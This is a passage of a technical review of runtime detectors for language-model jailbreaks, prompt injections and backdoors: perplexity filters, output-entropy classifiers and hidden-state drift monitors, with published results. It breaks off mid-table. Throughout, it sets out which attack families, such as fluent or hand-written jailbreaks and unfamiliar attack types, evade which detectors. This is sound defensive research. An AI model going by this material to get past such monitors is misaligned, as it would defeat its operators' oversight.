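# Runtime anomaly detection for language models using logit and embedding drift: what it catches and what evades it

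## What these detectors measure and what they are meant to find

A runtime anomaly detector for a language model is a program that reads numbers the model produces as it runs and raises an alarm when they depart from those of normal use. These numbers can be token probabilities, vectors that represent the meaning of a text, or the model's internal activations. A set of normal examples, called the baseline, defines normal use. Drift is the distance between a new reading and a reference, which may be the baseline, a clean version of the same text, or an earlier turn of the conversation. Operators add these detectors because tests before release miss some problems. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) point out in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* that a tampered model can pass every test on clean data and misbehave only when a particular trigger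 appears.

### From a prompt to a probability

To process a prompt, a language model first needs a tokenizer to split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each vector based on the tokens before it. The vector a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

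From the final hidden state of the last token, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into the output distribution, the probabilities over all possible next tokens:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Here lᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, so a monitor that receives only probabilities cannot detect a change that adds the same amount to every logit. The serving software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

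A monitor can take readings at several points along this path. It can read the prompt before the model runs. During the first pass over the prompt, called prefill, it can read the hidden states and the probabilities the model gives to the prompt's own tokens. These probabilities are used to calculate perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. Once the answer begins, the monitor can read the output distribution at each position, and finally the finished answer. The choice of reading point affects how early the monitor can act. Min and colleagues read hidden states at prefill and can block a request before the first word of a reply. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the first five output positions, so the model has started its answer by the time the detector decides, though the operator can still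 withhold it.

### Entropy, log-probabilities and cosine distance

Entropy measures, in one number, how spread out an output distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats. If four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely tokens.

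Candogan and colleagues compared the entropy of the first output token across 1,000 randomly selected benign and attacked prompts. Entropy was higher for attacked prompts because the probability was spread over more candidate tokens, whereas one or two candidates usually held most of it for a benign prompt.

Commercial interfaces that expose any of this usually return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. A log-probability is zero for a token with probability 1 and increasingly negative for less likely tokens. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) gives an example in which Google's Gemini model labels a lukewarm restaurant review. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. Exponentiating these gives probabilities of roughly 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%.

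Embeddings measure something else. An embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a text, and it usually comes from a separate encoder model, so it records nothing about how the monitored model reacted. To compare two embeddings a and b, most detectors use cosine distance:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8, so their cosine distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

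### Four kinds of trouble

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, an assistant that must never reveal the ending of a detective novel might refuse a direct request but name the murderer when asked to play an indiscreet librarian. Candogan and colleagues divide jailbreaks into token-level attacks, which use automated search to alter part of the prompt and often leave an unintelligible string in it, and prompt-level attacks, which rework the whole request and usually stay readable. A detector that works well on unintelligible prompts may fail to catch readable ones.

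Prompt injection places instructions in material that the model processes on someone's behalf. For example, an assistant may be summarising a user's email when one message contains an instruction to write a limerick about cheese instead. The user has done nothing wrong and may be the victim.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, a hobbyist might publish a modified model that answers normally until a prompt contains the words "copper teapot", and then replies in rhyme. The prompt can look innocent because the fault is in the model's weights. Min and colleagues have in mind organisations that download a fine-tuned model, or a small add-on file of adjusted weights, from a third party they cannot inspect.

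The fourth case is misuse by a legitimate user. A pupil with a valid school account pastes a take-home exam question into a tutor that the school provides for revision only. The pupil uses no trick, and the request may be identical to one an honest pupil would type the week before. Even providers with far more information than a drift score have trouble identifying this kind of misuse. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* warns that the company's classifiers for cyber and biology misuse may block legitimate work, because defensive and offensive activity can look similar at first.

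In one control experiment, Min and colleagues gave their monitor 100 harmful requests with no adversarial framing. It flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba. The models may well have refused many of those requests without the monitor. Still, the gap means that a good result on jailbreaks does not carry over to plain misuse, and that the detection rate can change with the underlying model.

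### Anomaly detectors and classifiers

An anomaly detector in the strict sense learns only from normal data, without examples of attacks. Min and colleagues fit theirs on 200 clean prompts. They record how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next, combine the changes into a score, and set the alarm threshold so that about a tenth of those prompts would exceed it.

A classifier learns a boundary between two labelled groups. Candogan and colleagues take the 50 likeliest tokens at each of the first five output positions, convert their probabilities to negative logarithms and feed them to a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm. For Llama 2, they trained it on 200 successful attacks, half from each of two attack methods, and 400 ordinary prompts. The test set contains new attacks from the same two methods. A high detection rate there shows that the classifier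 recognises known families of attack, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

Many methods called drift detection are trained on labelled attacks, so the name doesn't show which kind of detector a method is. Candogan and colleagues, for example, motivate their method with a shift in the output distribution but train it on labelled attacks. Anyone judging such a product should ask whether its designers used attack examples at any stage, including when choosing the layer and the threshold. A score fitted on normal data but tuned on attacks is a hybrid, and its published results depend partly on which attacks its designers had.

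Labelled training data does improve accuracy. Min and colleagues compared their monitor with LLMScan, a hidden-state classifier that needs labelled data for each model and each attack. LLMScan separated jailbreaks from ordinary prompts almost perfectly on three of the four models, but its overhead per prompt was 65 to 113 times that of their monitor. Anomaly detectors also need preparation, because their baseline has to resemble the traffic they will monitor. For the prompt-injection tests, Min and colleagues recalibrated on 80 clean samples from the same email or coding task instead of reusing their 200 general prompts.

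### The assumption they share

All these methods assume that an attack moves the measured quantity further than legitimate variation does. Min and colleagues assume that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer on clean input and that an attack forces an abrupt jump. Candogan and colleagues assume that an attack spreads the probability of the first tokens over more candidates. Both assumptions are empirical claims about particular models and attacks, and the architecture does not guarantee either.

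A detector can miss an attack that leaves its reading unchanged, or flag honest input that shifts the reading as much as an attack would. For example, a reply to a request for a cat's name could start with many different words, so the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word can be high even without an attack.

How much an attack stands out also depends on the surrounding text. When Min and colleagues hid malicious code in emails, their monitor flagged every case on all four models they tested. When they put code into programming questions, where code is normal, the detection rate fell to 43% on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B and 91% on Gemma-2-9B, but stayed at 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

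A damaged baseline causes a similar problem. In one of Min and colleagues' backdoored versions of Llama-3-8B, the planted behaviour had leaked into the model's answers to clean prompts. Readings for triggered and clean prompts nearly overlapped, and 77% of the triggered prompts got past the detector. The researchers leave this model out of their headline average for Llama-3-8B because it violates the condition that a backdoor stays hidden on clean input. Including it raises the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 9.4%. The exclusion is scientifically defensible, but an operator who downloads an unknown model cannot rule out this case in advance.

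### Counting the errors

In a test with 100 attacks and 100 legitimate inputs, a detector might flag 90 of the attacks and 10 of the legitimate inputs.

- The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks flagged: 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs flagged: 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks: 90 out of 100, or 90%. It falls steeply when attacks are rare, as they are in most real traffic.

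Unlike these three measures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the operator sets the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate input, so a detector that scores inputs at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5. If three attacks score 3, 5 and 9 and three legitimate inputs score 1, 2 and 4, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

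AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no operator could use in practice, so a high value does not show how well a detector will perform in service. In one of the tests by Min and colleagues, the best single layer reached an AUROC of 0.989, but 10% of the attacks passed the complete detector, which combines all the layers and uses one fixed threshold. Papers on defence also often report an attack success rate. Min and colleagues define this as the share of attacks that pass the detector, so a success rate of 1% in their results means a detection rate of 99%.

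### Who can read which signal

| Signal | What the monitor needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between embeddings | The text and a separate encoder | Anyone who handles the text |
| Perplexity of the prompt | The text and any language model that scores it | Anyone who handles the text |
| Entropy of the output distribution | Log-probabilities from the model in service | The host, or a customer whose interface returns them |
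| Change in hidden states between layers | The model's internals | The host only |

The third row has become harder to satisfy. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its Responses interface, listed log-probabilities as an optional extra on output text, with entries for the chosen token and its top alternatives. For the newest models, according to a November 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so operators cannot get log-probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, and the guide implies that they return log-probabilities when it is used. However, an operator who turns reasoning off for the monitor is not running the model in the mode most users want for hard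 tasks.

Documented support for log-probabilities has not always worked in practice. In a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers testing several OpenAI models could generally get the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives returned server errors on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. A later poster reported getting 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from its smaller version. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for 20 alternatives worked on the older GPT-4.1 nano. The alternatives matter because entropy cannot be computed from the chosen token alone, and even 20 of them give only an estimate because the rest of the distribution is hidden.

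Anthropic's compatibility layer lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software development kit (SDK). Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as ignored and the log-probability field in the response as always empty.

Google offered log-probabilities for Gemini and is now withdrawing them. Dong announced the feature in July 2025 for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with up to 20 alternatives per token. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still described it in December 2025, but the page's Japanese edition, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, no longer had the section in September 2026. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked whether the absence was a bug. An account whose affiliation the thread does not show replied that it was intended and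 that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. Reports on the older Gemini 2.5 models conflict. J_Kvt found that 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities, while a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that they had stopped there too. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, another developer found no fields for them in Google's newer Interactions interface.

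Users in the thread about Gemini 3 and 3.1 said that log-probability requests that had worked the day before suddenly returned an error. A detector built on a provider's log-probabilities can therefore stop working even if the customer changes nothing. Published results can become impossible to repeat on newer models for the same reason. Candogan and colleagues showed that their method could work with partial probabilities from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, but a customer of GPT-6 Astra cannot run the same test because they have only the text. An organisation that hosts an open-weight model such as Llama 3 on its own servers can read every signal in the table.

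## Filtering inputs by perplexity

An operator who has only the text can still run a perplexity filter by scoring each prompt with a small open model on their own server and flagging those that score above a threshold. The filter catches most of the unreadable jailbreaks that automated search produces, but it misses most readable ones.

### The formula and the window

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of a text's tokens:

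PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the scoring model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty at each step was the same as for a choice between four equally likely tokens.

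The formula takes an average, so a long normal passage can hide a short strange one. If a prompt has 90 tokens at a perplexity of 10, followed by 10 tokens at 10,000, the base-10 logarithms are 1 and 4. Their weighted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of 10^1.3, or about 20. That is low even for innocent text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a perplexity of 137 for the sentence "This film is good" under GPT-2, a small open model from OpenAI.

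Defenders therefore score the prompt in short windows and flag it if any window's perplexity is too high. A ten-token window over the strange passage scores 10,000. Fixed, non-overlapping windows might split the passage, and if two windows each held five of the strange tokens, both would score only about 316. A sliding window moves one token at a time, so one of its positions always covers the whole passage. But a 100-token prompt has 91 of these windows, any of which could raise a false alarm, and one rare name in a harmless prompt may be enough.

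### Why machine-made suffixes stood out in 2023

In 2023 Zou and colleagues published GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated search that adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. The search picks tokens for their effect on the model's reply, not for readability, so a language model usually gives the suffix a very low probability.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 GCG prompts from 67 harmful goals and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All scored above 200 except those that still contained the search's starting string of 20 exclamation marks, which the researchers did not count as real attacks. Those prompts scored below 18, presumably because repetition is easy to predict.

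They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Proper English mostly scored low, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is long because it contains a full request plus a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. Its F2 score, which combines precision and detection rate but gives detection rate more weight, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000.

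A month later, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that uses the defended model to compute each prompt's perplexity. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among AdvBench's harmful requests, which have no adversarial suffixes, so by design the filter passes plainly worded harmful requests and flags only strange text. Across five open models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed a version that scored ten-token windows. The windowed version also worked better against attackers who knew about the filter.

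### Readable attacks pass

Candogan and colleagues ran the same kind of filter as a baseline for their detector. They tested it only on attacks that had already succeeded against the model, so every attack it missed had produced a harmful answer. On Llama 2, the filter caught 98.6% of 800 GCG attacks but none of 300 attacks from AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts while keeping them fluent. On Vicuna, another open model, it caught 75.3% of the GCG attacks and none of the AutoDAN attacks. It also missed all 25 prompts from PAP, which relies on ordinary persuasion.

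In the Vicuna results, the filter apparently flagged all 150 attacks from PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another. This conflicts with Candogan and colleagues' inclusion of PAIR among the methods that avoid perplexity filters. Until someone repeats the measurement, it is weak evidence that the filter can catch readable attacks.

Prompts written by people are just as hard to catch. The two-feature classifier that did so well on GCG missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split for a perplexity filter tested on Google's Gemini. The filter worked on unreadable optimised text but did poorly on readable injections. An injection in an email can be a polite instruction to forward a message, which plenty of legitimate emails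 also contain.

Automated search can also produce readable suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that a prompt with a fluent suffix can have the same overall perplexity as normal text. Perplexity measured over smaller windows may still spike, but an isolated spike is weak evidence of an attack. Their method instead checks whether token entropy keeps drifting upwards.

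The filter did worst in the most recent test. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) used 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. The prompts use role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and they read as normal English. Testing each prompt on six open-weight models at five thresholds produced 3,000 records. The perplexity signal never raised an alarm, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks.

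The 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, each counted 30 times, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The number of successful jailbreaks also varies widely by model. IBM's Granite 4.1 accounts for about 260 of the 346, while OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 account for none. The absence of alarms is still convincing because it agrees with the AutoDAN result and the 23 missed human-written prompts.

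The filter in this audit also had a token-ratio rule, which stopped another 803 records (26.8%) in which no perplexity reading had crossed a threshold. Pratap and colleagues do not give a formula for the rule, but they list the detector's settings as a sliding window of ten tokens and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. These thresholds are probably multiples of some reference level, because they are too low for raw perplexities ("This film is good" scores 137). The 803 stops do not count as perplexity detections. They also do not show that the rule is useful, because the test included no legitimate prompts and the rule might stop just as many of those.

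The average attack success rate was 11.5% with the filter and 13.3% without it, but this drop is weak evidence that the filter protects models. On Gemma 4, the rate rose from 0% to 5% with the filter on. A filter that only reads prompts cannot make a model more compliant, so differences of this size probably come from variation between runs or from the automated judge.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that no threshold could catch the attacks without also rejecting most benign prompts, because the attacks have lower perplexity than the average benign prompt. This is plausible for fluent prompts, but their test included no benign prompts, so it cannot establish this.

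### Comparing attacks by likelihood

Researchers also use perplexity to compare attacks. An attack can have a higher reported success rate than another even though it produces gibberish that a simple filter would stop. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) addresses this by holding every attack to the same limit on how unlikely its text may be. This limit is part of the paper's threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker can do and what counts as a valid attack.

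The limit comes from a bigram model, which estimates the probability of a token from the one before it:

p(b | a) = (times b follows a) / (times a occurs)

If "ice" occurs 1,000 times in the reference text and "cream" follows it 200 times, the probability of "cream" after "ice" is 0.2. In the threat model, the filter computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens, with a threshold that lets 99.9% of natural text pass.

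A bigram model captures far less of the structure of language than GPT-2, but it has two advantages here. Its single table of counts scores every attack on the same scale, whichever model the attack targets, whereas perplexities from different language models are not comparable. The score is also easy to explain, because an analyst can look up the pair of tokens that pushed a window over the limit.

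The threat model also compares how much computation an attack needs with and without the filter. This comparison is useful for any perplexity filter, because an attack that stays within the limit passes by definition. Against an attacker who can stay within it, the filter's benefit is the extra computation the attack needs and any drop in its success rate.

Jain and colleagues think that requiring more computation from attackers can be a real defence. They estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, and the version they tested used 513,000 model evaluations. But Alon and Kamfonas needed only 50 hours on one graphics processor for their 1,407 prompts, or about two minutes each, though not every prompt would have worked. If a filter made the search take ten times as long, each prompt would take about 20 minutes.

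An attacker may also need to search for a suffix only once, because one found on an open model can work on other models too. The filter therefore deters someone who needs a new attack for every request more than someone who can reuse the same one. It adds no work for a person who writes a readable jailbreak by hand.

### Legitimate text that scores high

Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores among ordinary prompts that contained code, mathematics, words from other languages, misspellings or unusual symbols, particularly in single words and short phrases. Shi and colleagues report that code, web addresses and mathematics raised false positives on Gemini.

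A single typo can raise a sentence's perplexity above a filtering threshold. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, changing "This film is good" to "This film is goodd" raises its perplexity from 137 to 1,045. The best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found with the same scoring model was 997. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237.

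An unlikely token raises perplexity most in short prompts, which have few other tokens to dilute its effect. Suppose a typo produces one token with a probability of one in a million, and every other token has a perplexity of 10. A 100-token prompt then has a perplexity of about 11, and a four-token prompt about 178. Even without errors, short text tends to score higher because later tokens in a sentence are easier to predict. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) corrects for this by comparing each sentence only with others of the same length. A prompt filter could do the same.

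Random identifiers such as parcel numbers and passwords have high perplexity under any scoring model, however good, because their characters are unpredictable. If a tokenizer stores each group of three digits as one token, each token in a random number has 1,000 equally likely values, so even the best model will give the number a perplexity of about 1,000 on average. A long tracking number pasted into a support chat can therefore look much like a GCG attack to a windowed filter.

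The published false-positive rates vary widely. AlpacaEval, in the table below, is a set of ordinary instructions, and QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

| Test | Legitimate text | Whole prompt | Windowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, Vicuna 7B | AlpacaEval | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Same, Guanaco 7B | AlpacaEval | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Same, Falcon-Instruct 7B | AlpacaEval | 2.7% | 3.9% |
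| Same, average of five models | AlpacaEval | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| Candogan and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | AlpacaEval | 0.25% | – |
| Same model | QNLI | 3.55% | – |
| Same, Vicuna 13B | AlpacaEval | 0.25% | – |
| Same model | QNLI | 2.65% | – |
| *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* | Finnish | – | 68.7% |
| Same | Chinese | – | 0% |

The two Vicuna results on AlpacaEval differ by a factor of about 44, although both teams set their threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench. The teams used different sizes of Vicuna, and a threshold set by the most improbable prompt in a collection is sensitive to small changes in scoring. An operator therefore has to measure the false-positive rate with the filter's own scoring model and traffic instead of relying on a published figure.

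The language results are more worrying because a threshold that passes 99.9% of natural text overall rejected more than two-thirds of the Finnish text. It rejected none of the Chinese text, but if ordinary Chinese scores far below the threshold, strange Chinese passages may pass too. An operator with users in several languages needs a separate baseline for each language.

A better scoring model helps to some extent. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text, compares GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, a larger open model with more varied training data. GPT-2 did worse on multilingual text, where its probability estimates are less stable, and its false-positive rate was about six percentage points higher. Attack detection is a different task, but the finding is a reason not to choose GPT-2 just because the early filters used it.

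### What a perplexity filter is still good for

The filter takes little compute. In Candogan and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, it needed one pass through the model and averaged 0.39 seconds per prompt. SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on ten altered copies of the prompt, took more than 19 seconds. A host that already computes token probabilities at prefill can reuse them, and Shi and colleagues found that the filter added little to the cost of serving Gemini.

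In return, an operator gets good protection against unmodified GCG suffixes, which anyone can generate with the published code. This protection matters most for open-weight models and products built on them, because attackers can run the search directly on the weights. Alon and Kamfonas suggest that the method might also catch requests hidden in ciphers or in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, but they did not test it on either.

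A high perplexity score is a poor reason to block a prompt outright. A filter with the average false-positive rate that Jain and colleagues measured for whole prompts would block 63 of every 1,000 legitimate requests. They recommend passing flagged prompts to other defences, such as a model that paraphrases the prompt before the main model answers it. Paraphrasing tends to break a GCG suffix and usually leaves a legitimate request intact, so a false alarm causes only a short delay and perhaps a slightly worse answer. They also suggest using the flags to identify malicious users. Several high-perplexity prompts from one account in an hour are better evidence of an automated search than any single score, though an account that submits code all day needs its own baseline.

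## Reading the model's output probabilities

A perplexity filter scores only the prompt, so it can miss a fluent attack. Other detectors measure how the model responds to the prompt. Most use the probabilities of the first few output tokens, which the model already computes to answer. Others examine long stretches of the answer, or the model's predictions at its middle layers as it processes the prompt.

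### How Single Pass Detection works

Candogan and colleagues saw that an attack lowered most of the logits at the first output token and raised the entropy. They based their detector, Single Pass Detection, on these two changes.

The researchers offer a partial explanation for the shift. An automated attack such as GCG searches for text that makes the model likely to open with an agreeable word such as "Sure". The search minimises −ln p₁, where p₁ is the probability of that word. The derivative of this loss with respect to the word's own logit is p₁ − 1, which is negative, and the derivative with respect to the logit of any other token t is pₜ, which is positive. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the word's logit up and all the others down. The researchers present this as an intuition, not a proof, and they saw the same shift in attacks that do not use such a search.

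A model certain to say "Sure" would have an entropy near zero, so the argument does not explain the higher entropy. The entropy probably rises because a safety-trained model starts out almost certain to refuse, and a successful attack moves only part of the probability towards compliance. If "Sure" has 60% and the "I" of "I cannot help" has 40%, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If one of these words has 99% and the other has 1%, it is 0.06 nats.

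The detector takes the negative log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five output positions. A support vector machine then labels the resulting 5 × 50 matrix as benign or attacked. The probabilities come from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so the 50 at each position need not add up to 1.

The matrix stores the negative natural logarithm of each candidate token's probability. For example, if the model is confident and gives four candidates probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entries are 0.03, 4.61, 4.61 and 4.61. If it is less certain and gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entries are 0.92, 1.20, 1.61 and 2.30. The first entry is higher and the other three are lower. With 50 candidates, an attack that makes the model less certain therefore lowers most of the entries.

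A support vector machine separates two labelled groups with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The version used here allows a curved boundary. The researchers preferred it because it raised the fewest false alarms, although two other standard classifiers caught more attacks on Vicuna.

Every attack in the training and test data succeeded against its target model, according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The detector therefore learns to recognise a model that is about to comply. Its published detection rates do not cover failed attempts, which an operator may also want to know about.

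### Strong results on Llama 2, weaker ones on Vicuna

The first four columns of figures give the detection rate for each attack, and the last two give the false-positive rate on ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval) and factual questions (QNLI). The GPT rows come from a reduced version of the method that uses five probabilities per position.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP | AlpacaEval | QNLI |
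|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.75% | 100% | – | – | 0.25% | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 99% | 95.75% | 79.33% | 84% | 12.5% | 11.65% |
| Llama 3 | 98% | – | 85% | – | 2.25% | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 98% | – | – | 13% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 100% | – | – | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.25% | – | 71% | – | 16.5% | 10.8% |

Using the same features and the same kind of classifier on both models, the detector raised one false alarm in 2,400 legitimate prompts on Llama 2 and 283 on Vicuna. The number on Vicuna is too high for a detector that blocks requests by itself.

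Candogan and colleagues suggest that better-aligned models are easier to protect. When they trained the classifier on just one example of each attack, it caught 96.6% of attacks on Llama 2, with 0.29% false positives, but only 76.3% on Vicuna, with 23.1% false positives. This fits the idea that the classifier detects a conflict between refusing and complying, since a model with weaker safety training has a weaker tendency to refuse, which leaves less conflict to detect.

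Results did not improve steadily with newer models, however. Llama 3 had more false positives than Llama 2, and GPT-4o mini had more than GPT-3.5, although the Llama 3 classifier had only 34 attacks to learn from. Llama 2, Vicuna and the tested version of GPT-3.5 date from 2023, and Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini from 2024. Their results are evidence that the method can work, but they are a poor guide to its error rates on a model released in 2026.

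Some of the difficulty on Vicuna arises because the detector reads so little of the model's output. Replacing the probabilities with the final layer's hidden states cut false positives on Vicuna to 0.25% on AlpacaEval and zero on QNLI. It also raised detection of PAIR to 90.8%, but lowered detection of PAP to 64%, a loss of five prompts out of only 25 in the test. An operator who hosts the model could therefore do better by using its hidden states.

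The comparison with SmoothLLM depends on how refusals are identified. In the main test, SmoothLLM wrongly refused between 31% and 91% of legitimate prompts on Llama 2, but the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry". With Llama Guard as the judge instead, the best version of SmoothLLM caught 99.75% of GCG attacks and 97% of AutoDAN attacks on Llama 2, with no false positives. Single Pass Detection's clear advantage on Llama 2 is speed, since it takes 0.23 seconds per prompt and SmoothLLM takes about 39 seconds. On Vicuna, it was also much better at catching AutoDAN attacks, of which the same version of SmoothLLM detected only 23.5%.

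### Attacks and legitimate text outside the training data

Candogan and colleagues also trained the Vicuna classifier on some attacks and tested it on others. Each column below is a training set, and each row is a test attack.

| Attack in the test | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR | Trained on GCG and PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 13.25% | 2.25% |
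| PAIR | 5.33% | 0% | 82.67% | 70.67% |

A classifier trained only on GCG attacks missed every AutoDAN attack, and vice versa. Jailbreaks therefore don't all disturb the output distribution in the same way, and the matrix seems to record a different pattern for each family of attack.

The detector generalises within a family of attacks. After training on PAIR, it caught 84% of PAP attacks, which also use a language model to write persuasive prompts. After training on GCG, it caught 71% of attacks from another search method. The researchers do not consider the dependence on training data a major disadvantage, because retraining takes a few seconds. But the operator first needs successful examples of the new attack, and until they are available the detector may miss nearly all of it.

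Unfamiliar but legitimate text can cause false alarms. On programming tasks from the CodeXGLUE collection, the Vicuna classifier flagged 67.6% of harmless prompts, which fell to 8.6% after training on 200 similar tasks. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% without extra training. An operator who adds a coding feature to a chatbot may therefore have to retrain the detector before launch, even if the model hasn't changed.

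### Working with only five probabilities

The commercial interfaces in the study returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, so Candogan and colleagues compensated by reading 25 positions instead of five. The change made almost no difference on Llama 2, where the detector caught every attack with 0.54% false positives. On Vicuna, detection fell from 93.7% to 78.9%, and false positives rose from 11.8% to 14.1%.

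For GPT-4 they report 85% detection at 9.5% false positives. The detector caught 34 of only 40 attacks, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The rate also depends on the mix of attack types, since the detector caught all 25 AutoDAN attacks but only nine of the 15 GCG attacks. The classifier was trained on just 15 attacks, so a larger training set might improve the result.

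Reading 25 tokens also delays the decision. Twenty-five tokens are often a full sentence, and a product that streams its output would show that sentence to the user before the detector produces a result.

### Using the confidence of one token

A simpler detector uses only first-token confidence, the highest probability at the first output position. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) flag a prompt if this confidence falls below a threshold. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection, makes two changes meant to widen the gap in confidence between attacks and ordinary prompts.

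One change is to place a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before every prompt. This tends to make the model more confident on ordinary prompts but has less effect on attacks. Measurements of which input words influenced the first token suggest that this is because the instruction had less influence when a jailbreak followed it.

The other change is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and can change which of two prompts has the higher top probability. In an example from the paper, one prompt produces logits of 10, 9 and 1, and another produces 10, 8 and 8. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79 at a temperature of 1, but 0.62 and 0.58 at a temperature of 2. The second falls further because two other tokens have fairly high logits. The detector uses this temperature only for its own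 reading, so the reply does not change.

The table gives AUROC for AutoDAN and for Cipher, an attack that encodes the request. Both versions use temperature scaling, so the difference between them comes from the added instruction.

| Model | AutoDAN, no instruction | AutoDAN, with instruction | Cipher, no instruction | Cipher, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
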